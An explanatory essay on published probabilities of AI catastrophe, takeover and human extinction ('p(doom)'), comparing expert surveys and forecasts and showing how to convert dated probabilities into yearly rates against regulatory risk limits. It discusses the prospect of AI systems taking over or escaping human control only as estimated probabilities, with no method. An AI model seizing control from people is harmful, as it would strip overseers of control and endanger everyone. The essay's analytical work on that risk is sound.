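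The first five figures are consistent with each other. The 22% for any takeover consists of 15% for systems that people build and 7% for the smarter systems that might follow. Of the 20% chance that most humans die, 11 percentage points come from takeovers and 9 from other causes. Adding those 9 points to the 22% for takeovers gives 31%. The remaining 15 points of the 46% are for futures that people ruin without a takeover or mass death.

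If a reporter had asked Christiano for his p(doom) in 2023, he could therefore have accurately answered 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on what the reporter meant by doom. The highest is about four times the lowest. Assumptions about prevention matter almost as much, since his probability that AI systems built by people take over rises from 15% to about 50% if nobody tries to prevent it.

Christiano thought the "no effort" condition was seriously ambiguous, because companies would take some precautions just to make a good product, and those are hard to separate from efforts to prevent a takeover. One reader gave a probability of at least 95% under a different condition, that whatever people try turns out to be insufficient. That condition comes close to assuming the disaster, so the reader and Christiano, whose estimate was 50%, disagree less than they seem to.

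None of these figures is strictly a probability of extinction. By "most humans die", Christiano meant that more than half do. But he also said the 20% was fairly close to the fraction of humanity he expected AI to kill, averaged over all outcomes. That average is also the chance that a randomly chosen person dies, which makes the 20% easier to compare with a regulator's limit on individual risk. A 20% chance over ten years averages about 2% a year, or about 20,000 times one in a million.

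That 2% applies only to the ten years after somebody builds powerful AI. If that happened in 2040, the 2% would cover the 2040s, and the figures would imply no such risk in 2030. To get a probability for a calendar decade, a reader would need a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, which Christiano's figures don't include. The period for takeovers is also less exact than the period for deaths. When a reader asked whether the 7% for later takeovers had a ten-year limit, Christiano answered that almost all the takeover risk fell within ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to distinguish the risk with that limit from the risk without it.

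Christiano returned to the subject in September 2026, in the week he joined OpenAI's board. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". According to Axios, he also expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and says "most people could die" if that happens. He gives events, a condition and a rough period, but no probability. His statements sound more urgent than the 2023 figures, but they don't show how far any of those figures has moved.

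### Why speakers give loose numbers

Several of these speakers say that their probabilities are not measurements. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Christiano wrote that he gave his numbers to communicate a belief, and told readers to treat them as having half a significant figure. He said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence.

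Irving likewise claims no precision for the 50%. It reflects several unresolved basic debates about AI, which Irving doesn't expect anyone to settle until it is too late to change course. The number supports a call to pause AI development now, and 40% or 60% would presumably support it just as well. Axios reports that inside AI companies, too, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

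Others in the field prefer to avoid percentages. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune that the risk is "not zero" and that anything more specific would be guessing. The AI researcher Yann LeCun also considers every estimate a wild guess, but said that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Scribner.

Gold (2026) objects to loose numbers in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, arguing that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says 10%, journalists and other non-technical people assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. Some critics went further and called Hubinger's post fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Axios points out that prominent researchers had been giving similar figures for years.

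Gold's criticism is fair where a speaker gives a number without saying that it is a guess. Hubinger's "over 10%" is very loose, but it can be converted to a yearly rate because it covers a stated decade. Extra digits can't replace a time period. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put p(doom) at 99.99%, which averages about 60% a year if it covers ten years and about 9% a year if it covers a century.

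A speaker may also have a good reason to leave out the time period. Someone can feel fairly sure that superintelligence would be deadly but have little idea when anyone will build it. Adding "by 2036" would then require a guess about timing, which could be worse than the guess about the danger. Christiano dealt with this by counting the period from when somebody builds powerful AI.

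## Surveys and forecasts with fixed dates

People who give a p(doom) often leave out the period because nobody asked them for one. In a survey, the organisers choose the event and the date, and everyone answers the same question, so the answers should be easier to compare with a yearly limit. Several research groups have surveyed people about AI disasters in this way since 2022. Their figures for 2030 still range from 0.0001% to more than 20%, because they asked different people about very different events.

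### The death of a tenth of humanity

The newest expert figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts, including people from industry and academia, who make monthly forecasts about AI. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and also included members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of short-term predictions.

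The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the event as a global catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That would be more than 800 million deaths.

The five-year window specifies how fast people must die. If AI killed 1.5% of the population each year for 20 years, about a quarter of humanity would be dead, but fewer than 10% would die in any five-year period, so the disaster wouldn't count. The window is easy to mistake for the period the forecast covers. The median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050, about 24 years after the survey. Dividing the 2% by five instead of 24 would give a yearly risk about five times too high.

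The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has asked about nearly the same event in two other projects. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and related subjects. The other project, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), asks AI models instead of people. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced it in September. The table gives the median answers from all three projects.

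| Project and date of forecast | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, October 2022 | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT, October 2022 | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP, May to June 2026 | Expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) also gives a forecast of 0.01% for the next 12 months. The forecasts come from AI models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each week, every model does its own web research and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. AIRO publishes the unweighted median, which for four models is the average of the middle two.

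With only four models, one can differ a lot from the rest without much effect on the median. For 2050, the lowest answer was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. The median was 6%, so the other two answers must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5's answer was at most a third of any of theirs.

The XPT experts' probability for 2030 is nearly the same as LEAP's. The XPT figure, from October 2022, covers a little over eight years to the end of 2030, while the LEAP figure, from 2026, covers only about four and a half, so it implies a higher yearly risk. For 2050 and 2100, LEAP's probabilities are less than half of the XPT experts' and imply a lower yearly risk.

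These were different experts, so that doesn't show that experts have changed their minds. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted the tournament report as finding that about 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Another pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to the idea of an AI catastrophe.

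Even the higher rows are low compared with the personal estimates. Hubinger gives a probability of over 10% that *everyone* dies within ten years, which is at least twice LEAP's median probability that a tenth of humanity dies by 2100.

When FRI launched AIRO, it drew a similar contrast between LEAP's 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 and a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which it attributed to Dario Amodei. This quotation is less suitable because Amodei's quoted words mention neither extinction nor a period. A reader who expected a p(doom) to include both may have added them.

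### Slow progress, rapid progress and AGI

LEAP's experts also gave forecasts conditional on two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. The first and last rows below show these conditional probabilities, and the middle row repeats the overall figure from the previous table.

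| Progress in AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Any | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

FRI summarises the difference between the scenarios as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

Both scenarios describe progress only up to 2030, and AI that is still an assistant then could overtake people in 2035. The slow scenario's 1% by 2050 includes whatever risk the experts attached to that possibility, so it isn't the risk if AI remains an assistant.

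Combining the scenarios into an overall figure requires the probability that experts assign to each one. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which it described as the average expert's probabilities until FRI corrected the description. The numbers are the shares of panelists that experts expected to choose each scenario. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect a fifth of the panel to choose rapid progress. Multiplying the estimate for the rapid scenario by 23% would therefore not weight it by the scenario's probability.

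After the XPT, FRI asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. Hadshar, in a post written with FRI, compares the answers with the same people's earlier, unconditional forecasts of extinction by AI. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%.

Dividing the overall figure by the conditional one gives only a rough idea of how much of the superforecasters' low estimate came from doubt that AGI would arrive. If AGI were the only source of danger, the result would be the chance that AGI arrives by 2070, about 23% for the superforecasters and 33% for the experts. But the later question was not limited to extinction caused by AI, and a ratio of two medians may not match anyone's actual view.

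AIRO's condition is much narrower. The models forecast the best AI system's score on a capabilities index six months later. Given a score at the 75th percentile of each model's forecast, the estimated risk of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

### From a million deaths to extinction

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is far less severe than extinction. Of FRI's three projects, only the XPT has published medians for both. The extinction question was whether AI would wipe out humanity or reduce it to fewer than 5,000 people.

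| AI-caused extinction, XPT medians | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The ratio of catastrophe risk to extinction risk is smaller for later dates. Superforecasters judge catastrophe to be 100 times as likely as extinction by 2030, but about six times as likely by 2100. In AI experts' estimates, the ratio falls from about 18 to 4. So no fixed factor converts LEAP's or AIRO's catastrophe figures into extinction figures, and anyone who uses them as a p(doom) for extinction will overstate that risk by an unknown amount.

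Forecasts that specify a death toll are easier to convert into individual risk. If a catastrophe kills between 10% and 100% of people, a given person's chance of dying in it is between one tenth of the catastrophe's probability and the full probability. LEAP's 5% forecast for such a catastrophe by 2100 therefore implies an individual risk of between 0.5% and 5% over that period.

The XPT's forecasters spent far longer on these numbers than survey respondents usually do. They went through four stages, worked in teams and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for persuasive ones. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward it, so FRI paid people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower risks, with a median for extinction by 2100 of 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts,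 a group of only five people.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of argument barely changed either side's forecasts, even though participants had incentives to share the best arguments. The gap in the table is therefore probably not due to a misunderstanding of the question.

Forecasts are much higher for less severe events. LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, about 30 times the figure for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year. Superforecasters gave it 70% and the public 35%.

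The highest figures for 2030 come from a study whose threshold for deaths lies between these two. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 kinds of AI risk would be over the five years to late 2030. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise.

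The average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. If governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", both figures fell to 12%, and none of the 24 was below 5%.

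These figures are dozens of times higher than LEAP's 0.3% for almost the same period, but a catastrophic outcome here meant any one of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. A single hurricane can cross the financial threshold, as Katrina did in 2005. Saeri and colleagues cite this broader definition as one reason these figures are so much higher than the XPT's.

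They also report means, whereas FRI reports medians. A few very high answers can pull a mean far above the median.

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% probability of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, has "most" instead of "many". The claim is easy to support if the catastrophe is a million deaths. Ten per cent over five years is about 2% a year, roughly 100 times the frequency at which HSE considers an accident that kills 50 people intolerable. However, HSE's limit applies to a single industrial activity, while the experts were judging AI as a whole. The limit also doesn't apply to a loss of $100 billion in which nobody dies. The study doesn't separate the two kinds of catastrophe, so readers can't tell how much of the 10% would break a limit on deaths.

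Saeri and colleagues call the 10% a descriptive reference level for comparing the 24 risks, and it did not come from any of those frameworks either. They warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below it.

### Adding "within the next 100 years"

All these questions state a period. In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, put the same question to similar people with and without a stated period, which shows how much difference the period makes. The group contacted people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

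Near the end of the survey, each person received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause and the period.

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no period | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
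| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no period | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Adding a 100-year period to the question left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points. That drop may be due to which respondents happened to receive which question. The answers varied so widely that a gap of this size would occur by chance about one time in eleven even if the period made no difference.

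Taken literally, the means imply that about 89% of the risk falls within the next century. This is plausible, since most people who expect AI to be dangerous presumably expect the danger well before 2123. If so, a reader converting an undated estimate from an AI researcher could treat it as covering about 100 years.

But respondents may also have paid little attention to the period and reported a general level of worry, as Turner may have done with "one in three". The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because nobody answered both versions. Asking another group about a much shorter period, such as ten years, would have helped. If that group's median had also been 5%, that would have suggested that respondents were ignoring the period.

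The third question gives some reason to suspect this kind of inattention. It asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, which can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general because it is one form of it. Yet respondents gave it a median probability twice as high and a mean 3.2 percentage points higher, a difference that chance alone would produce less than one time in a hundred. Mentioning a loss of control seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. This change in wording moved the mean more than adding a time period did.

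In another question in the same survey, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction". The mean for extremely bad was 9%, lower than the 16.2% from the other question. One would expect it to be higher, because respondents had to assume that the dangerous technology exists, and the category includes disasters short of extinction. They may have given a lower number because they also had to assign probabilities to the good outcomes.

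Wording also affected when respondents expected such machines. Some gave the probability that the machines would exist by certain years, and others gave the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. The first group's answers implied an even chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied one within 17. This difference alone could double or halve the result of converting an estimate that assumes superintelligence.

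The 2023 survey is now three years old. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, but *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and they had not appeared on the AI Impacts blog by May 2026.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

Grace's FAQ also discusses whether people who answer "5%" mean something much smaller. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of very capable AI had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. As Grace argues, this shows that the 5% did not come from researchers with a special concern about AI. But it also fits with people writing 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

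Alongside the XPT, FRI also asked college graduates from the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. In one version of the question, they answered with a percentage, as in the tournament. In the other, they gave odds in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of very unlikely events for comparison.

The median was 5% in the first version and about 1 in 15 million in the second, a ratio of 750,000, even though the event and period were the same. Some accounts give the second figure as 1 in 30 million, which would double the ratio. Grace and colleagues describe the gap as nearly six orders of magnitude. As yearly averages, the first median is hundreds of times above a limit of one in a million per year, and the second is about a thousand times below it.

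The test changed both the examples and the answer format, so it doesn't show which mattered. The examples may have reminded people how small a probability can be, or the percentage format may have raised the answers by suggesting a whole number between 1 and 99. In the comments under FRI's announcement, one reader proposed testing the two separately by showing some people rare events in percentages and others everyday events in odds. Another reader expected the odds format to lower the answers even with very few examples, because people mostly encounter odds in contexts like lotteries.

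It isn't clear how far the result applies to experts, since neither the tournament's experts nor the surveyed AI researchers took the test. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it probably mattered less in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the issue replied that a weaker effect could still be enormous. If a change of format lowered experts' answers by a factor of 10,000 instead of nearly a million, the XPT experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100 would become about 1 in 330,000. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' quantitative training might partly protect them from the effect, and note that those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers.

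### What each design can show about a rate

A probability for a single date gives only an average rate between the survey and that date. For the "100 years" version of the AI Impacts question, that average covers a century in which AI will presumably change a great deal. The versions that don't specify a time period don't give a rate.

The Delphi study covers just five years, but it gives a separate average probability for each of 24 kinds of risk, and these can't simply be added together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the risks were all different descriptions of the same few disasters, the total could be close to the highest single figure, about 22%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated.

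LEAP, AIRO and the XPT asked about several dates, so their results show roughly how forecasters spread the risk over time. Of LEAP's 5% risk by 2100, 0.3 percentage points come by 2030, another 1.7 by 2050 and the remaining 3 in the second half of the century. The first 12 months of AIRO's forecast make up nearly a quarter of the time to the end of 2030 but contain only about a fiftieth of the risk, so a constant hazard rate would describe that forecast poorly.

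Subtracting one median from another is only approximate, because the median respondent may be a different person for 2030 than for 2050. Probabilities for fixed dates also don't show whether a risk is a state risk or a step risk. Suppose one forecaster expects a small, steady danger throughout the century, while another expects nearly all the danger to come in the year of a single transition but has no idea which year that will be. Both could give exactly the same probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

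The exposure unit in all of these surveys is worldwide AI development. No question was about a single company or model, so calculating a rate per release would require at least a count of releases and a way to divide the risk among them.

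## Turning a dated probability into a yearly rate

A 10% chance of disaster over ten years works out to slightly more than 1% a year, if the chance is the same every year. At exactly 1% a year, the chance of getting through all ten years would be 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4%, so the ten-year risk would be only 9.6%.

To find the exact figure, work with the chance that nothing happens. Let P be the probability of a disaster over T years, and p the chance in each single year. The chance of no disaster in the whole period is 1 − P. It is also (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives

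yearly probability = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

For the running example, this is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%.

### The constant-rate formula

The formula for the hazard rate is slightly different because it treats time as continuous instead of cutting it into years. Lancaster University's *Continuous Markov chains*, a set of course notes, derives it in a few lines. Suppose the hazard rate has a constant value λ, and S(t) is the chance that nothing has happened by time t. In a short further time h, the chance of the event is about λh, so

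S(t + h) ≈ (1 − λh) × S(t)

S therefore shrinks at every moment in proportion to its current size. A quantity that starts at 1 and shrinks in this way must equal e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. At the end of the period, S equals 1 − P. Taking natural logarithms (ln) gives

rate = −ln(1 − P) / T

The natural logarithm of 0.9 is −0.1054, so the rate in the running example is 0.01054 per year, again about 1.05%.

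The rate and the yearly probability are almost equal only when the risk is small. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% covered five years, the rate would be 1.84 per year, which can't be a probability because it is above 1. The yearly probability would be 84%.

These formulas are routine in medicine. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies*, a study of ways to prevent blood clots after hip and knee replacements, uses them to turn two-year probabilities of complications into yearly ones. A 10% chance over two years, for example, becomes 5.1% per year. *Progressive health states and transition probabilities in pediatric dental caries*, a review of research on tooth decay in children, uses them to compare studies that followed patients for different lengths of time. The review also states that the method assumes the hazard stays constant, events occur independently, and the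 past has no effect on the future.

Amodei gave no period for his 25%, so the table uses three to show how much the period affects the yearly rate. It also treats his "really, really badly" as extinction, but only for the arithmetic.

| If 25% covers | Yearly rate | Multiple of one in a million per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | about 2.9% | about 29,000 |
| 30 years | about 0.96% | about 9,600 |
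| 100 years | about 0.29% | about 2,900 |

### When plain division is good enough

Dividing the probability by the number of years always gives too low a rate. The size of the error depends on the probability, not the length of the period. The table uses a ten-year period.

| Probability over ten years | Plain division | Constant-rate formula | Plain division is too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.100% a year | 0.1005% a year | 0.5% |
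| 10% | 1.0% | 1.05% | 5% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 13% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 6.9% | 28% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 23% | 61% |

For probabilities up to about 25%, plain division understates the yearly rate by a fraction roughly equal to half the probability, or about a tenth for Christiano's 20%. This error is negligible next to the uncertainty in the estimates. Christiano says his own answers vary by far more than that from day to day. Plain division is fine for most published estimates and misleading only for probabilities above 50%.

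### From a yearly limit to a century

The same formulas also work in the other direction. To turn a yearly probability into a probability over n years, calculate

1 − (1 − p)^n

Multiplying a yearly risk by 100 gives a good estimate of the risk over a century only if the yearly risk is small. At one in a million per year, it gives one in 10,000, which is almost exactly right. At 1 in 1,000 a year, HSE's upper boundary for workers, it gives 10%, still close to the correct 9.5%. At 1% a year, it gives 100%, but the correct figure is 63%.

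With small probabilities, the comparison between an estimate and a limit reduces to one line:

estimate ÷ limit ≈ P / (limit × T)

Because the formula divides by T, knowing only that the speaker meant "between 10 and 100 years" leaves a tenfold range in the answer. For example, a 10% estimate gives a yearly risk between 1,000 and 10,000 times a limit of one in a million per year.

That range makes no difference to the verdict on 10%, which would meet the limit only if it covered about 100,000 years.

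For lower estimates and looser limits, leaving out the date can change whether the risk appears to exceed the limit. The XPT's superforecasters put AI-caused extinction at 0.38% by 2100, about 78 years after the tournament. This averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, half of HSE's upper boundary of 1 in 10,000 for the public. A reader who saw only "0.38%" and assumed it covered a decade would calculate a yearly rate nearly four times the boundary.

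### Conversions in a published database

Aird (2020) compiled a database of estimates of existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. For estimates of total risk from all causes, the database has one column for the risk per year and another for the risk per century, both assuming a constant rate.

| Estimate | As stated | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
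| Toby Ord, 2020 | about 17% in 100 years | 0.19% | 17% |
| Fergus Simpson, 2016 | 0.2% per year | 0.2% | 18.14% |
| John Leslie, 1996 | at least 30% in 500 years | 0.07% | 6.89% |
| Nick Bostrom, 2002 | probably at least 25%, no period | error | error |

After conversion, Simpson's risk is nearly three times Leslie's, although Leslie's figure looks the most alarming as stated and Simpson's looks trivial. Bostrom's estimate has no period, so the spreadsheet correctly displays an error message in both columns.

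The assumption affects some rows more than others. Ord's 17% already covers a century, so dividing it into years only spreads out the risk he stated. Simpson's 0.2% is also a judgement about the coming century, so scaling it up to a century is reasonable. But the database also turns an estimate of 0.3% to 0.4% a year, made specifically for 2009, into nearly 30% per century, which extends it to 99 years that the original estimate doesn't cover.

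Even Ord's yearly average is a poor estimate of the risk in any particular year. According to the same database, about 10 of the 17 percentage points come from unaligned AI (AI that doesn't share human aims), and another 3 from engineered pandemics. If Ord expects these technologies to mature over several decades, the risk in 2020 was well below 0.19%, and the risk in some later years is well above it.

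### Rates that change over time

The constant-rate formula remains useful when the hazard changes. Course notes from McGill University (2013) give the general version. The chance that nothing happens by time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫ h(t) dt)

where h(t) is the hazard rate at time t and the integral adds it up from the start to T. So −ln(1 − P) is the total hazard over the period, however unevenly it falls, and dividing by T gives the average.

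A single dated probability gives only that average, but two show a little more. If P₁ is the probability by time T₁ and P₂ the probability by a later time T₂, the average rate between them is

ln[(1 − P₁) / (1 − P₂)] / (T₂ − T₁)

For example, AIRO's forecasts of 10 September 2026 gave a 0.47% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030 and a 6% chance by the end of 2050, so the chance of no catastrophe falls from 99.53% to 94% over those 20 years. The natural logarithm of 0.9953/0.94 is 0.0572, and dividing by 20 gives a rate of 0.00286 per year, or 2.9 per thousand. The rates for the other intervals are calculated the same way.

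| Interval | Length | Probability by the end | Average rate per thousand per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 1 year | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Then to the end of 2030 | 3.3 years | 0.47% | 1.4 |
| 2031 to 2050 | 20 years | 6% | 2.9 |
| 2051 to 2100 | 50 years | 12.3% | 1.4 |

Taken alone, the 12.3% probability by 2100 gives an average rate of 1.8 per thousand per year, about 18 times the rate for the first 12 months.

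A regulator can find that the same forecast falls within a risk limit or exceeds it by using either the risk in the first 12 months or the average yearly rate to 2100. In the first 12 months, one person's risk of dying in AIRO's catastrophe is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on how many people it kills. That range is within HSE's tolerable region for the public. At the average rate to 2100, the yearly risk is between about 1.8 and 18 in 10,000, and even the low end is above that region.

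The very low first-year figure is somewhat suspect, though. The Forecasting Research Institute also published AIRO's forecasts for a catastrophe from any cause, which are 0.04% within 12 months and 1.1% by the end of 2030. Subtracting the AI figures leaves roughly 0.03% and 0.63% for all other causes, including nuclear war and pandemics. That would make the yearly risk from those causes about six times as high after the first 12 months as during them.

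It is hard to see why it would. The first-year figure may be low because a war or pandemic that begins next summer might not have killed a tenth of humanity by September, or because the AI models give very low numbers when the deadline is close. Either effect could also be lowering the first-year figure for AI, in which case the forecasters' yearly risk actually rises less steeply than the table suggests.

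AIRO's figures also change with its weekly updates. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives less than 5% by 2050 instead of 6%, perhaps from a later run. At exactly 5%, with the 2030 figure unchanged, the yearly rate for 2031 to 2050 would be 2.3 per thousand instead of 2.9.

### A flatter forecast from the expert panel

LEAP's experts spread the risk more evenly. The next table converts their forecasts, including those for slow and rapid AI progress, and those from the XPT and AIRO into average rates per thousand per year. The rates are for the death of more than a tenth of humanity because of AI (at least a tenth for AIRO).

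| Forecasters | To the end of 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, any progress | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| AIRO | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| XPT AI experts | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

LEAP's overall forecast averages 0.7 per thousand a year both to 2030 and to 2100, so a constant rate describes it well. But LEAP's earliest date is the end of 2030, so the forecast would not show a lower risk in the first year. AIRO's forecast would also look much flatter without its figure for the first 12 months, and LEAP's experts may expect an equally low risk in that period.

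The scenarios differ in the timing of the risk as well as its size. Under rapid progress, the yearly risk is highest before 2030, whereas under slow progress it more than doubles after 2030. This makes sense if the experts think the danger comes with very capable AI, which arrives sooner in the rapid scenario. A reader who thinks AI is on the rapid path should therefore not assume a low rate for the next few years.

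The XPT's superforecasters gave the steepest rise in yearly risk. In 2022, they put it about 30 times higher after 2030 than before. Spreading their 2.13% probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 evenly over the period would have given a yearly rate more than 20 times what they forecast for the 2020s.

### Medians and rounding

These interval rates are less solid than they look, because the medians for different dates may come from different people. Suppose three forecasters answer as follows:

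| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | Risk added between the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 10% | 9.9 points |
| B | 1% | 1.1% | 0.1 points |
| C | 2% | 2.1% | 0.1 points |
| Median for each date | 1% | 2.1% | 1.1 points |

The medians imply that 1.1 percentage points of risk fall between 2030 and 2050, but none of the three believes anything close to that. B and C think almost all of the risk comes before 2030, and A thinks almost all of it comes later.

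Calculating each person's rate before taking the median would avoid this, but it requires the individual answers. The problem is smaller with AIRO because three of its four models give similar figures for 2050.

Rounding matters most for small figures. If AIRO's 0.01% is rounded to the nearest hundredth of a per cent, the unrounded figure could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%. The average rate to 2100 would then be between 12 and 35 times the first-year rate, rather than exactly 18. LEAP's 2% by 2050 could be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5% before rounding, which would put the rate for 2031 to 2050 between 0.6 and 1.1 per thousand. The small peak in LEAP's overall forecast may therefore exist only because people prefer to give round numbers.

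Forecasters can avoid the problem with medians by drawing a complete curve that shows how much risk they assign to each year. Unlike a set of medians, an average of complete curves is always a forecast that one person could consistently hold. In September 2020, eight people drew such curves in a LessWrong discussion about existential catastrophes from any cause. The average of their curves gave a 19.3% chance of catastrophe before 2120, or about 0.2% a year, with the highest risk in 2040.

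Eight volunteers on a forum can't represent anyone else, but their methods help explain the shape of the curve. At least two of them multiplied their forecast for the arrival of AGI by a probability of around 50% that things would go badly, so their risk for each year followed directly from their guess about timing. One contributor put about seven times as much risk in the 2030s as in the 2090s and felt uneasy about having that much confidence in the timing. Another dated the catastrophe to the point when nobody could still prevent it, which could be years before anyone died, so a yearly limit on deaths would count the same catastrophe in a later year.

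### When nobody knows the rate

So far, we have assumed that the forecaster knows the hazard rate, even if it changes. If a coin is known to be fair, the chance of tails on the next toss is 50% even after a million heads in a row. But a forecaster who says that the chance of a disaster is 1% a year doesn't know the true rate. If nothing happens for 50 years, the forecaster will probably conclude that the estimate was too high.

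Suppose the forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be safe, with a yearly chance of zero, or dangerous, with a yearly chance of 2%. The average is 1%, which is the right figure for the first year. A constant 1% would add up to 63% over a century. But the century's risk is zero if the world is safe and 87% if it is dangerous, so the correct figure is the average of the two, about 43%. Over any longer period, the risk could never exceed 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the world is safe.

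The forecaster's estimate of the yearly risk also falls as time passes without a catastrophe. After 50 such years, the probability of the dangerous world is down to about 27%, and the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is about 0.5%. The estimate falls only because the forecaster has learned which world is more likely, since nothing has become safer. This could partly explain the drop in AIRO's rate after 2050, because anyone who reaches 2050 without a catastrophe has some evidence that AI was less dangerous than it seemed.

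A constant 1.4% yearly chance of nuclear war gives a 76% chance over a century. If 1.4% is instead the average of a range of possible rates, the chance over a century is lower, about 57% for a moderately wide range.

### A formula for an unknown rate

A common way to describe this kind of uncertainty is the Beta(1, b) distribution, which spreads the forecaster's belief over all yearly chances p between 0 and 1. The weight on each value is

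b × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

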